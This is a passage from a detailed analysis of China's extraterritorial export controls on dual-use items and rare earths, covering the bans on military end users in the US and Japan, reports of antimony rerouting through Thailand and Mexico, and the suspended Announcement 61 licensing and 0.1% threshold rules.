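An origin test is easier to apply than a percentage when goods move unchanged, because the trader does not have to value every component. It gets harder when someone processes the goods on the way. If the Thai company turns Chinese antimony metal into antimony oxide, the main form in which the United States imports antimony, the oxide may no longer count as Chinese, since customs rules commonly give a product a new origin once processing has changed it enough. MOFCOM's Chinese text uses the ordinary word for origin, 原产, without defining it, so smelting Chinese metal in Thailand could be read either as taking it out of the ban or as evading the ban.

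The notice is also limited to "dual-use items", which in Chinese practice means the items on the country's control list. It therefore does not restrict the transfer of a grade or compound of antimony that is not on the list, even if the material comes entirely from China.

### What MOFCOM has suspended

The metals clause was in force for about eleven months before MOFCOM's *公布调整实施商务部公告 2024 年第 46 号的决定* (2025) suspended it from 9 November 2025 to 27 November 2026, as part of a wider truce with Washington. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that, three days before the suspension was due to end, MOFCOM extended it by two months, to 27 January 2027.

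The military clause stays in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) makes clear. The liability sentence also stays in force, at least for military sales. MOFCOM's decision suspends only the second clause, and Pillsbury lists the liability sentence with the military clause among the rules still valid.

For now, a Thai trader can send Chinese gallium to a civilian chipmaker in Arizona without violating Announcement 46, but still cannot send it to a supplier that will use it in a radar for the US Air Force. The trader may also have promised the Chinese authorities, in an end-use statement, not to pass the gallium on to anyone, and the suspension does not cancel that promise. Chinese exporters also still need licenses for these metals under general rules that predate the ban and apply to every destination. The suspension applies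 only from the day MOFCOM announced it, so on its face it does not cover sales made between December 2024 and November 2025.

The military clause covers far more goods than the metals clause and requires much more of the seller. A trader can tell from the address whether antimony is going to the United States, but may have no way to find out whether an American machine shop will use a Chinese component in a missile. The notice contains no list of military users. MOFCOM has named some companies separately, through its restricted-party list. It added ten American entities on 22 June 2026, during the truce, according to CMS's *China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit* (2026).

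### The ban on military goods for Japan

MOFCOM used the same design against Japan on 6 January 2026. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had made remarks about Taiwan the previous November that MOFCOM (2026) described as hinting at armed intervention in the Taiwan Strait. MOFCOM's Announcement 1 of 2026 prohibits exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users, for Japanese military uses, and to "any other end users and uses that could contribute to enhancing Japan's military capabilities". It took effect immediately, with no wind-down period (Crowell & Moring, *China Announces New Export Controls Targeting Japan*, 2026).

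The ministry's English statement repeats the liability sentence almost word for word. Organisations and individuals "from any other country or region" who transfer Chinese-origin dual-use items to Japan in violation of the ban "will be held legally accountable".

GvW's *China Bans Exports of Dual-Use Items to Japanese Military* (2026) concludes that the measure against Japan resembles the American one but goes further, because of its wording about enhancing military capabilities. A shipyard that builds ferries is not a military user, but if it also repairs destroyers, a better machine tool for its ferry work might free capacity for the destroyers. The text does not rule out counting this as enhancing military capabilities. But Japan has never faced an equivalent of the metals clause, so Chinese gallium can still go to a Japanese maker of phone chargers.

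Legally, the ban on dual-use exports to Japan covers only military customers and uses. But Nishimura & Asahi's *中国政府による日本向けの両用品目の輸出禁止措置について* (2026), a Japanese law firm's newsletter from two weeks after the announcement, mentions press reports that suppliers of dual-use items had approached Japanese importers about halting shipments. One would expect this from a vague rule with heavy penalties, since a Chinese exporter could lose much more by wrongly accepting a military order than by wrongly refusing a civilian one.

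### Eighty Japanese names

On 24 February 2026 MOFCOM placed 20 Japanese entities, including Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' shipbuilding company, on its restricted-party list, and another 20, including the carmaker Subaru, on its watchlist. It added that the January ban still applied to Japanese companies on neither list.

On 29 June MOFCOM added 20 more names to each list. It justified this by saying Japan had since deployed offensive weapons and launched offensive missiles overseas. It maintained that the measures would not affect normal trade and that companies acting in good faith had "absolutely nothing to worry about".

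CISTEC's *中国当局が日本企業等を「輸出規制管理リスト」(計 20 団体)及び「注視リスト」(計 20 団体)に追加掲載（速報）* (2026) gives the names on both lists. The June restricted-party list starts with the National Institute for Defense Studies and three defence equipment laboratories. Most of the rest are specialised companies, many named after Mitsubishi groups, such as Mitsubishi Electric Software and MHI Maritech. MOFCOM listed them individually, and the announcement has no rule extending a listing to a company's subsidiaries. The watchlist is more civilian and includes two drone companies, two nuclear fuel companies, two machine makers from the Komatsu group and five companies from the electronics group Oki.

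Once a company is on the restricted-party list, the ban applies whatever the purpose of the purchase. The June announcement, which Sinocism's *MOFCOM Announcement No. 27 of 2026* (2026) gives in Chinese and English, prohibits Chinese exporters from supplying the 20 entities with any dual-use item. It also prohibits organisations and individuals outside China from transferring Chinese-origin dual-use items to them, and orders everyone to stop deals already under way. Chinese exporters can apply to MOFCOM in special circumstances, but the announcement offers no such route to foreign sellers, such as a Korean distributor.

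The watchlist, by contrast, imposes conditions on Chinese exporters, who must go through the usual watchlist procedure and also promise that the goods will not contribute to Japan's military capabilities. Foreign resellers have no new duty towards watchlisted companies beyond the January ban.

CISTEC points out that the ban applies even to Japanese firms that do not export. A company in Osaka is "outside China", so it violates the ban if it sells a Chinese-origin dual-use item to a listed company in Nagasaki. In American terms, the ban covers in-country transfers as well as reexports. It also binds the foreign subsidiaries of Japanese companies.

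None of these texts has an end date, and the suspension for the United States does not cover Japan. The June listings appear to be the latest change. The January ban therefore remains in force as of early December 2026, and 40 Japanese entries remain on the restricted-party list and 40 on the watchlist, unless MOFCOM has removed any without announcing it.

### Antimony by way of Thailand and Mexico

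The metals clause offers the best test of whether the bans work abroad, because customs statistics record where metals come from. *Antimony*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary (Klochko, 2026), reports that China supplied 66% of American antimony oxide imports between 2021 and 2024. If the ban had stopped Chinese antimony and no other supplier had replaced it, imports should have fallen sharply in 2025.

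| Year | US imports of antimony oxide (tonnes of antimony content) | Average antimony metal price (dollars per pound) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 19,100 | 5.31 |
| 2022 | 17,000 | 6.18 |
| 2023 | 14,000 | 5.49 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | 10.24 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 39,000 | 25 |

Americans paid far more for antimony, but China's ban on exporting it to the United States is only part of the reason. The price had already climbed from $9.80 a pound in August 2024 to $18.10 in December, after China announced that antimony exports to all countries would need licences. It rose by another half, to $27.50, in the first six months of the ban.

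Some of the new supply may have been Chinese antimony shipped through Thailand and Mexico. Reuters' *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025) compared American and Chinese customs data with private shipping records. The United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in almost the previous three years combined. Both countries mine little antimony and have one smelter each, and Mexico's reopened only in April. Over the same months, both became top-three markets for Chinese antimony exports, although neither had been in the top ten in 2023.

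According to shipping records, Thai Unipet Industries, a subsidiary of the Chinese producer Youngsun Chemicals, sent at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products from Thailand to the United States between December and May, about 27 times its volume a year earlier. The buyer was Youngsun & Essen in Texas, which had bought most of its antimony trioxide from Youngsun Chemicals before the ban and seems to have since moved its orders to the Thai subsidiary.

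This is strong circumstantial evidence of rerouting, but it does not show that anyone violated Announcement 46. The shipping records do not identify the origin of the raw material, and Reuters found no specific evidence of transshipment in them. If Unipet processed Chinese metal in Thailand, it would again be unclear whether the product counted as Chinese. Ram Ben Tzion, whose company Publican vets shipments, told Reuters that the evidence of transshipment was clear but that trade data could not identify the companies responsible.

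At the pace of those five months, the Thai and Mexican route would have supplied about 9,200 tonnes in a year, less than a quarter of American oxide imports in 2025. The real share is probably lower, since the Geological Survey counts only the antimony in the oxide, while customs data usually give the full weight. Either the route grew a great deal after April or most of the increase came from somewhere else. The Geological Survey's summary can't be used to determine which, because it has no breakdown by country for 2025 alone.

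Gallium is shipped in smaller quantities and is easier to hide. Levi Parker, the founder of the American firm Gallant Metals, told Reuters that he obtained about 200 kg a month from China. Agents bought it from producers, and a shipping company sent it through another Asian country in packages labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. He wanted 500 kg but feared that larger shipments would attract attention. So the ban limited his supply somewhat, mainly by making Chinese logistics firms careful. American law does not prohibit buying these metals from China.

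### Whom China has punished

China is not publicly known to have fined, prosecuted or blacklisted any foreign company for passing on goods in breach of either ban. MOFCOM complained in May 2025 that overseas entities had "colluded with domestic lawbreakers", but did not name them. It has listed Japanese companies, but as buyers that strengthen Japan's military, and it did not accuse them of reselling anything.

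Chinese courts have meanwhile sent people in China to prison. Chambers and Partners' *Import and Export Criminal Cases*, an overview of customs enforcement in 2025, describes a man named Chang who bought more than 325 tonnes of gallium, germanium, antimony and their compounds and had accomplices declare them as ordinary goods. The court sentenced him to 17 years in prison and fined him 6 million yuan. It also fined the logistics company that handled his customs paperwork and sentenced the company's responsible staff to three years.

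In a separate case in Shenzhen, the ringleader Wang Wubin was sentenced to 12 years in prison for smuggling antimony ingots in February and March 2025. His group tried to move 166 tonnes, of which customs seized 96. That is a large amount compared with China's legal exports of antimony ingots, which fell 90% to 327 tonnes in the first ten months of the year, according to Caixin Global's *China Jails Critical Mineral Smugglers for Up to 12 Years* (2025). Smugglers have a clear motive, since antimony cost about $36,000 a tonne in Europe and $23,000 in China in December 2025.

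These men committed their offences at the Chinese border by exporting without a licence, so a court could have convicted them even without Announcement 46. There has been less enforcement at the foreign end of the trade. Hong Kong authorities seized a cargo of antimony ingots in April 2025 but announced no arrests at the time, according to *Chinese court sentences 27 people for smuggling antimony ingots* (Howe, 2025).

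The Chambers overview contains one piece of contrary evidence. Its English version says that overseas companies "may" face criminal investigation, while its Chinese version says that they sometimes appear as co-defendants of Chinese exporters. Neither version names such a company or describes a case. Even if the Chinese version is right, joining a smuggling plot inside China is different from reselling goods that left the country legally.

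The closest China has come to acting against a foreign reseller was in May 2024, before either ban. JETRO records that MOFCOM publicly accused the American company Caplugs of passing goods bought in China to other American companies on the Unreliable Entity List. This is a separate blacklist, which MOFCOM can use to bar foreign companies from trading with China or investing there. Caplugs received a warning. CISTEC, evidently describing the same case, writes that the Chinese authorities demanded a plan to prevent a repetition and threatened to list the company if it refused.

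The Caplugs case suggests that if MOFCOM chose to enforce the newer bans, it would start by threatening to blacklist the reseller. That threat should work well against a company that does a lot of business in China, but it would do little to a small trading company set up for a few shipments, because its owner could close it and open another.

Thai Unipet ought to be an easier target than either, because its parent is in China. James Hsiao, a partner at the law firm White & Case in Hong Kong, told Reuters that these laws apply to Chinese firms even when the transaction takes place abroad, and that prosecutors can pursue a seller who did too little to identify the final user. If no case has followed, the reason may be political, since the United States was negotiating over these metals for much of 2025 and China has allowed the sales again since November. Or Unipet may have done nothing wrong.

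Parker let Reuters publish his name and his company's but would not identify his suppliers because of what might happen to them. This suggests that people in the trade think the danger falls mainly on suppliers.

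## The October 2025 rare-earth rules

The bans on passing goods to the United States and Japan apply only to items of Chinese origin. Announcement 61, which MOFCOM issued on 9 October 2025 under Article 49 of the 2024 regulation, also covered products that foreign factories make from Chinese rare earths or with Chinese rare-earth technology. It required sellers outside China to get a MOFCOM licence before shipping these products from one foreign country to another, even to civilian buyers. Only part of the announcement had taken effect when MOFCOM suspended it on 7 November, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

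China had apparently tried something similar by letter. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites South Korean press reports that Beijing wrote to Korean makers of transformers, batteries, displays, electric vehicles, aircraft parts and medical devices soon after it put export controls on seven rare earths in April 2025. The letters told them not to export equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the US military or its contractors, and threatened sanctions if they did. Announcement 61 was much broader because it also covered civilian sales, but it gave companies a published list and a way to apply.

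### Which goods needed a licence

The annex to Announcement 61 has two parts. The first lists 13 materials: seven metals (samarium, dysprosium, gadolinium, terbium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium), four alloys, and the oxides of dysprosium and terbium. The second lists products: samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium, parts and assemblies containing either kind of magnet, and sputtering targets made with the seven metals. Manufacturers bombard a sputtering target with ions to knock atoms off it, and the atoms form a thin film on another surface, such as a silicon wafer.

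Neodymium is not among the 13 materials, so the announcement does not cover a neodymium magnet without terbium or dysprosium, however much Chinese neodymium it contains.

Under MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号 公布对境外相关稀土物项实施出口管制的决定* (2025), the official text, a seller outside China needs a licence for three classes of goods:

- (a) listed products made abroad, if listed materials of Chinese origin make up 0.1% or more of their value;
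- (b) listed materials or products made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, separating or smelting rare earths, making magnets, or recycling;
- (c) listed materials or products that originated in China.

CSET's English translation, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), can easily mislead readers about (b). In the translation, (b) covers goods "that use rare earths originally produced in China" and that a foreign plant makes with rare-earth technology of any origin. In the Chinese text, the words for "originating in China" describe the technology, and the clause does not mention where the material came from.

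Suppose a plant in Malaysia uses a process licensed from a Chinese company to separate dysprosium oxide from Australian ore. The official text requires MOFCOM's permission to ship the oxide to Japan, even though the oxide contains no Chinese material, but CSET's version does not. If a magnet maker in Estonia uses Chinese dysprosium and Japanese technology, CSET's version would cover its magnets at any percentage, but the official text covers them only if they reach the threshold in (a). Mengyun Qiu of the Chinese law firm AllBright makes a similar mistake in Chambers (2026), saying that the foreign-made item itself must originate in China. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* is correct on this point.

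The technology clause has no minimum share and no cut-off date, so, read literally, it covers a plant that bought Chinese know-how twenty years ago. The clause is less clear about which technology counts. White & Case links it to the technologies that MOFCOM controlled the same day in Announcement 62. CISTEC reads it as covering all Chinese technology in these fields, whether or not it is on a control list. The difference matters most for technology in the public domain, which Announcement 62 exempts but Announcement 61 does not.

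The licence requirement applied only to exports to places other than China. A Japanese company could ship a motor to a factory in Shenzhen or sell it to another company in Japan without a licence, but needed Beijing's permission to ship it to a factory in Vietnam. The announcement covered all other destinations, which is a broad reading of Article 49, since that article refers only to "specific" destinations and recipients. Qiu understands the article as normally limited to cases such as certain destinations, military users and listed companies.

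MOFCOM applied (c) from the day of publication, 9 October 2025, until 7 November. During those four weeks, a trader holding Chinese terbium metal in Rotterdam needed a Chinese licence to send it to Boston. The other two clauses were due to start on 1 December and have never applied, so no foreign company has had to calculate a percentage or trace the history of its production process to comply with Announcement 61.

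### The 0.1% calculation

A factory in Thailand might make and sell a $200 motor module with magnets that contain $0.50 of Chinese dysprosium.

share = (0.50 ÷ 200) × 100 = 0.25%

The Chinese dysprosium makes up 0.25% of the module's value, two and a half times the 0.1% threshold. A motor module is a component or an assembly, so on the wording of the announcement the factory would need a Chinese licence to ship it to Germany. Replacing half the dysprosium with material from another country would only cut the share to 0.125%, which is still above the threshold. To avoid the requirement, the factory would have to get the value of the Chinese dysprosium below $0.20 per module. A fall of more than 60% in the price of dysprosium would also bring it below that level, without any change to the product.

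The neodymium in the same magnets does not count towards the share, even if it is Chinese. JETRO reviewed the rule in February 2026 and found it unclear how to calculate the share. Companies cannot tell from the announcement whether to value dysprosium at the price they paid or at the current market price, or how to separate its value from the price of a finished magnet. MOFCOM had issued no detailed rules before it suspended the announcement.

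The threshold is slightly inconsistent. Clause (a) covers products at "0.1% or more", but the model declaration attached to the announcement refers to products above 0.1%. A $200 module with exactly $0.20 of Chinese dysprosium would meet the threshold in clause (a) but not the one in the declaration.

### Whether finished products count

Suppose the German customer builds six of the modules into a $40,000 robot and wants to sell it to a buyer in Mexico. Does the customer need a licence from MOFCOM?

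The annex gives some reason to think that a finished robot is not covered. Its section on magnets ends with "parts, components and assemblies" that contain them, and a finished robot is not obviously any of these. White & Case describes (a) as covering magnet materials and targets. S&P Global goes further and treats the magnets and targets as the "finished products" whose value a company has to measure.

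The declaration gives a different impression. It warns the recipient that another item made with the goods falls under the announcement if, in CSET's translation, it "can be used independently" and Chinese rare earths make up more than 0.1% of its value. It does not limit these other items to the products in the annex. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) accordingly advises companies to test finished items against the threshold "for each independently usable item". Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies* describes the test as one of value "per usable unit".

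A robot can be used independently. If the company measures it as a whole, the six modules contribute $3 of dysprosium, or 0.0075% of the price, so the robot is well outside the controls. It would need $40 of listed Chinese material to reach the 0.1% threshold. A cheaper product reaches the threshold more easily. In a $400 pump with one module, the dysprosium is 0.125% of the price.

But someone could also use the module on its own, and its share is still 0.25% after the German company bolts it into the robot. If MOFCOM tested each module in the robot, the company would need a licence after all. Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* comes close to this reading, reporting that motors, semiconductors and telecoms equipment made with even a small amount of rare earths processed in China would need licences.

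In April 2025, after putting the seven elements under ordinary export control, MOFCOM issued guidance that kept simple magnet products such as rings under control but exempted more heavily processed goods such as motors, speakers and headphones. SMM's *China Issues FAQs Clarifying Control Scope of Rare Earth Dual-Use Items* (2025) summarises this guidance. According to CISTEC, later guidance extended the exemption to rotors with embedded magnets, many sensor parts, and consumer goods such as magnetic toys and phone cases. If the exemption also applied to Announcement 61, even the $200 module would be exempt. CISTEC thought this uncertain because the announcement expressly covers parts, components and assemblies.

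| Reading of Announcement 61 | $200 module | $400 pump with one module | $40,000 robot with six modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The April exemption for motors applies | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Only products in the annex count | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Every usable product counts, measured as a whole | Covered (0.25%) | Covered (0.125%) | Not covered (0.0075%) |
| Every usable module inside a product counts | Covered | Covered | Covered |

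The robot is probably outside the rule. Only the last reading covers it, and that reading fits the text worst, because the declaration's test applies to the item a company has made, not to the parts inside it. The phrase about independent use may be meant only to stop a seller from packing a box of magnet assemblies with an expensive machine and calculating one low percentage for the whole shipment.

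The pump and the module are harder cases. Pillsbury notes that a Chinese factory needs no licence to export electronic components made from these magnets. If the April exemption did not carry over, the factory's Thai competitor would, oddly, need a licence to sell much the same motor to the same customer.

### Who could expect a licence

MOFCOM would have rejected "in principle" applications to sell to foreign military users or to companies on its restricted-party list or watchlist. The same policy would have applied to any application where the goods would or might be used for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, military purposes or improving military potential. Qiu points out that MOFCOM has not defined a foreign military user.

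The refusal policy also extended to subsidiaries and branches in which a listed company held 50% or more. This was the first such rule in China's export controls. MOFCOM introduced it ten days after the American Affiliates Rule, with the same percentage, and White & Case calls it a direct response. It was narrower than the American rule in that it applied only under Announcement 61. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) adds that it did not in theory reach subsidiaries of companies on China's other blacklists, though those subsidiaries might face closer scrutiny.

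The inclusion of the watchlist seemed to have almost no practical effect in October 2025, because MOFCOM had not yet published one. The list now has 40 Japanese entries, including Subaru. Chinese exporters can still get licences to sell to them, but under Announcement 61 a Korean company that wanted to ship dysprosium magnets to Subaru, or to a firm Subaru half owns, would in principle be refused a licence. If the suspension ends and the text is unchanged, the watchlist will affect these companies much more seriously.

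Ordinary civilian sales needed a licence but faced no special obstacle. Foreign sellers could apply through MOFCOM's online system, directly or through a company, law firm or trade association in China. The Chinese version of the documents took precedence. JETRO lists the usual requirements: identity documents for the applicant's managers, the sales contract, a technical description or test report, and certificates of the end user and end use. A company unsure whether its goods fell under the rule could ask by email.

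Foreign sellers did not need a licence to export goods for humanitarian relief, which the announcement describes as emergency medical care, public health emergencies and disaster relief. They had to report the export to MOFCOM by email within ten working days and promise that nobody would use the goods to harm China's security or interests. A manufacturer probably could not have relied on this exemption to sell routine hospital equipment.

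Announcement 61 specifies no penalties for foreign sellers. Qiu believes the general fines in the 2024 regulation apply, at five to ten times the value of the illegal business, but the regulation leaves that uncertain.

### Chip inputs, chipmaking machines and finished chips

Applications would go through case-by-case review if the end use was developing or producing logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 layers or more. The same review would apply to the production equipment, test equipment and materials used to make those chips, and to the development of AI with potential military uses. The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. Layer counts describe flash memory, which stores data, so the clause does not name the high-speed working memory that sits beside AI processors.

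The clause lists only end uses. It determines how MOFCOM reviews an application for something that already needs a licence, which means a magnet, a sputtering target, a part with a magnet in it, or one of the 13 materials. Jones Day reads it this way. The clause is easy to misread as a control on chips. CSET's introduction to its translation describes the controls as applying notably to "semiconductor- and AI-related devices and components" made outside China, provided they contain the magnet or target materials. White & Case also refers to semiconductor and AI "items" listed in the clause.

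The clause applies most directly to chip inputs. A Japanese company that makes scandium targets from Chinese scandium needs a licence to sell them to a plant in Taiwan that produces 3-nanometre processors, and MOFCOM reviews applications case by case. The plant uses up the targets in production, so it has to keep buying them.

The machines in the plant depend on the same elements. According to Geopolitechs, both lithography machines and the ion implanters that fire charged atoms into silicon contain dysprosium magnets. Some other chipmaking equipment needs samarium-cobalt magnets. A motor supplier that ships such magnets across a border to a toolmaker would need a licence, reviewed case by case. Geopolitechs also mentions the yttrium oxide and yttrium fluoride that line etching chambers, but the annex lists yttrium only as a metal and in sputtering targets.

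As with the robot, whether the complete machine needs a licence depends on whether it is measured as a whole. If it is, a $100 million machine would need one only if it contained at least $100,000 of listed Chinese materials. Spare parts are more likely to need a licence, because a replacement motor or magnet assembly is shipped separately and has a much lower price, so a smaller amount of those materials would reach the threshold. A toolmaker might therefore need Beijing's permission to ship parts for repairs even if it could deliver the new machine without it.

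The annex covers the listed magnets and targets, as well as parts that contain the magnets, but not products made with the targets, so a thin film of scandium on a finished chip does not bring the chip under the rule. Even if the declaration's wording about "other items" were read to include chips, a $100 chip would have to contain more than ten cents' worth of listed Chinese material, which is a lot for a film that thin. A Korean company could therefore sell its finished memory chips to an American customer without asking MOFCOM, though its suppliers might have needed permission before the chips were made.

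The AI part of the clause is stranger, since developing AI has no obvious use for magnets. It could matter for data-centre hardware such as disk drives and cooling fans, if they contain the listed kinds of magnet. Almost any general-purpose AI model has potential military uses, so the wording could cover components for many data centres. The clause also overlaps with the refusal policy for goods that "may" improve military potential, so an official could put the same shipment under either, though the more specific clause should normally prevail.

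Chinese and Japanese lawyers disagreed about what case-by-case review would have meant. Qiu labels these uses "generally not approved", but the official text applies that treatment only to military and listed users, weapons of mass destruction and terrorism. Another Chinese firm, Han Kun, says in *中国出口管制新规要点解析* (2025) that case-by-case review does not necessarily lead to refusal. The firm thinks the clause targets the most advanced part of the chip industry and lets China keep the final decision on its rare earths there. In *中華人民共和国輸出管理法に基づくレアアース規制関連公告等の分析と日本企業への影響* (2025), the Japanese firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune expected stricter scrutiny than usual. JETRO could not tell how the procedure differed from an ordinary one.

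The practical effect would have depended on how MOFCOM used its discretion. Under the text, it could have approved every civilian chip plant's targets within weeks, or held up one plant's applications while approving those of its competitors.

### The declaration that travels with the goods

MOFCOM cannot track dysprosium through a series of foreign factories by itself, so Announcement 61 required each seller to give the next buyer a compliance declaration. The declaration had to state the share of controlled Chinese rare earths in the goods and the buyer's duties under the announcement, including the duty to issue a declaration of its own.

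For the Thai motor module, each company would need only its supplier's declaration and its own prices to calculate the share. A Chinese exporter sells dysprosium metal to a magnet maker in Japan and enters 100% on the form. The magnet maker uses $0.50 of the dysprosium in a set of magnets worth $8 and tells the Thai factory that the share is 6.25%. The factory multiplies $8 by 6.25%, divides the result by the module's $200 price, and tells its German customer that the share is 0.25%.

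Foreign exporters had to complete a declaration even when the goods stayed in one foreign country. CSET's translation misleadingly limits this duty to transfers "within China", but the Chinese text refers to domestic transfers by foreign exporters, and CISTEC reads it as covering sales inside the country of production. A Japanese magnet maker selling to a motor factory in Nagoya would therefore need no licence, but would still have to complete the declaration.

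According to Han Kun, the purpose is to extend China's compliance requirements step by step down the global supply chain. But if one company fails to issue a declaration or enters the wrong figure, every company after it lacks reliable information. The announcement lets buyers request the declaration from their suppliers, but buyers who have one must still do their own checks.

### Technology and the people who know it

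Announcement 62, which took effect on 9 October, restricted exports of rare-earth technology. MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 62 号 公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025) requires a licence to export technology for mining, separating and smelting rare earths, making magnets, and recycling. It also covers know-how for assembling, adjusting, maintaining, repairing and upgrading production lines. Design drawings, process settings and simulation data count as technology.

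China had already restricted much of this technology under a separate technology catalogue, which Geopolitechs traces to foreign trade law. Announcement 62 moved it into the export control system, which gave MOFCOM clearer authority over people. As under the 2020 law, "export" includes giving the technology to a foreigner anywhere, and the announcement lists means such as licences, investments, exhibitions, tests, joint research projects, consulting contracts and jobs. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune notes that Japanese law controls technology transfers to individuals by residence, whereas the Chinese rule depends on nationality and also covers organisations.

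A separate clause requires Chinese citizens and organisations to get a licence before giving any substantive help to rare-earth mining, processing, magnet making or recycling abroad. A retired engineer from Baotou would need one to advise a separation plant in Australia, even if the advice contained no controlled technology. Geopolitechs compares the clause to the American restrictions on US persons who support Chinese chipmaking.

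Ordinary goods may also need a licence. A Chinese company that sells a standard pump to a rare-earth mine in Brazil must apply for a licence first if it knows the pump will be used for rare-earth mining. Shippers, banks, customs agents and online platforms must not assist a violation, and must ask their customers whether a deal that might involve controlled technology needs a licence.

CISTEC thought the announcement also covered foreigners who pass the technology to other foreigners abroad. This reading goes further than the text, which defines an exporter as a Chinese citizen or organisation, or anyone located in China. A German engineer in Munich would not meet that definition, but Announcement 61 would cover listed magnets that a German plant made using the engineer's Chinese know-how.

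To apply for a licence to give controlled technology to a foreigner in China, an exporter must provide the recipient's passport details, former countries of long-term residence, education, career, and any past or present links with military institutions. The recipient needs a new licence after leaving China for any country other than their own. Basic scientific research, information needed for an ordinary patent application, and technology already in the public domain are exempt. However, publishing controlled technology without a licence is punishable, so an engineer cannot avoid the licence requirement by posting drawings online.

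These restrictions could have slowed the search for alternatives to Chinese supply. Asia Business Daily gives the example of MP Materials, which developed the Mountain Pass mine in 2017 with support from China's Shenghe Resources. Under Announcement 62, Shenghe would need a licence to help a similar project. MOFCOM has suspended this announcement too, so the requirement does not currently apply, although the older technology catalogue is a separate set of rules.

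### MOFCOM's explanation

MOFCOM presented both announcements as non-proliferation measures. Its statement of 9 October, which appears in English in SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025), accused unnamed foreign organisations and individuals of supplying Chinese rare earths to military users, either directly or after processing. It accused others of illegally obtaining Chinese technology and using it to make goods for military users. The statement described no particular case.

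This explains much of the rules' text. If a foreign factory can turn Chinese dysprosium into a magnet and sell it to a missile manufacturer, a control that stops at the Chinese border or covers only unprocessed goods does not work. A high value threshold would not work either, because the dysprosium in a guidance system may be worth very little compared with the whole system.

The diversion that MOFCOM described does not explain why a civilian motor needed a licence. MOFCOM could have banned transfers to military users, as it did for the United States in 2024, and left other trade alone. Perhaps it wanted a licence for every sale because sellers cannot always identify a military customer. But the special treatment of advanced chips, most of which go into civilian products, is hard to connect with that diversion. Mayer Brown criticised the controls for covering a wide range of commercial goods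 without reference to their security uses.

A few days later, MOFCOM also accused the United States of a double standard. It pointed out that the American control list has more than 3,000 items and the Chinese one about 900, and that the lowest American de minimis threshold is 0%. It also complained that Washington had introduced a string of new restrictions, including the Affiliates Rule, within 20 days of the September trade talks in Madrid. On 16 October, a spokesperson said the measures were not aimed at any particular country (Xinhua, *China to optimize rare earth export controls, facilitate legitimate trade*, 2025).

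Han Kun read MOFCOM's answers to mean that the rules were both a targeted response to recent American restrictions and an improvement of China's own system. That is probably about right. The 50% clause looks like a reply to the Affiliates Rule, and MOFCOM could have added it quickly. The two-part annex, the declaration and the technology rules must have taken longer to write than the ten days since the American rule. MOFCOM had also notified other governments before it published them. Officials probably had most of the package ready, and the American rule probably affected when they issued it.

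### Tracing and cost

MOFCOM predicted that the impact on supply chains would be "very limited". It promised to approve every compliant application for civilian use and to consider general licences and exemptions. It did not say how many companies or shipments would be affected.

CISTEC expected a considerable burden on everyday trade, because companies would have to find out whether Chinese rare earths were present in assemblies several steps removed from the original magnet. It did not estimate the cost. With such a low threshold, a company would have had to trace the dysprosium in a module to learn whether it contained ten cents' worth or fifty, and the tracing costs about the same in both cases. Many companies would have had to do this for products that turned out to be exempt.

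Kim Daegwon, a Korean customs broker, was more relaxed. He told Asia Business Daily that manufacturers can trace the origin of rare earths because they all have to keep a bill of materials, which records each input's supplier and price. That should work for a magnet maker, but a robot manufacturer's bill of materials is more likely to list a motor and its supplier, with nothing about the metals inside. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune told Japanese companies to review their bills of materials and build systems for tracking the value of Chinese rare earths, which suggests that existing records were not enough.

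The licensing process also raised worries about disclosure. Kim thought Chinese officials would probably review the bill of materials before granting a licence. Gracelin Baskaran of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, warned that companies might have to hand over customer details and technical specifications to get one. For a supplier of chipmaking equipment, this would mean giving the Chinese government information about its customers' most advanced production lines while China is trying to build up competitors in the same field.

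ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of lithography machines, was preparing for disruption, according to an anonymous source cited by Geopolitechs. The source was particularly concerned about needing China's approval to reexport products containing Chinese rare earths, and said ASML was lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives. The company declined to comment.

The ordinary controls of April 2025 stayed in force after the suspension, and they indicate how much weight to give MOFCOM's promises. In December, a survey found European businesses already affected by Chinese export controls or expecting to be. A MOFCOM spokesman replied that China had consistently approved compliant civilian applications in good time, as Wang (2025) reported in China Daily. Exporters and officials evidently disagreed about what counted as good time or as compliant. Under Announcement 61, foreign companies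 selling to one another would have had the same argument with MOFCOM over goods that never passed through China.

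## How the two governments suspended their rules for each other

MOFCOM suspended Announcement 61 on 7 November 2025 to carry out its side of a deal with Washington. On 10 November the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, which BIS had issued on 29 September and published in the Federal Register the next day.

### Restricting companies through their owners

The Affiliates Rule extends the Entity List's restrictions to any firm in which a listed company owns at least 50%, even if BIS has not named that firm. It does the same for the Military End-User List, an American list of foreign military customers.

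Suppose BIS lists a Chinese drone maker that owns 60% of a battery company, 50% of a joint venture with a German sensor firm, and 49% of a software company. Under the rule, an American exporter needs a licence to supply the battery company or the joint venture wherever it would need one to supply the drone maker. The rule doesn't cover the software company. Because exactly 50% is enough, equal joint ventures with listed companies are covered even when the other owner is in an allied country.

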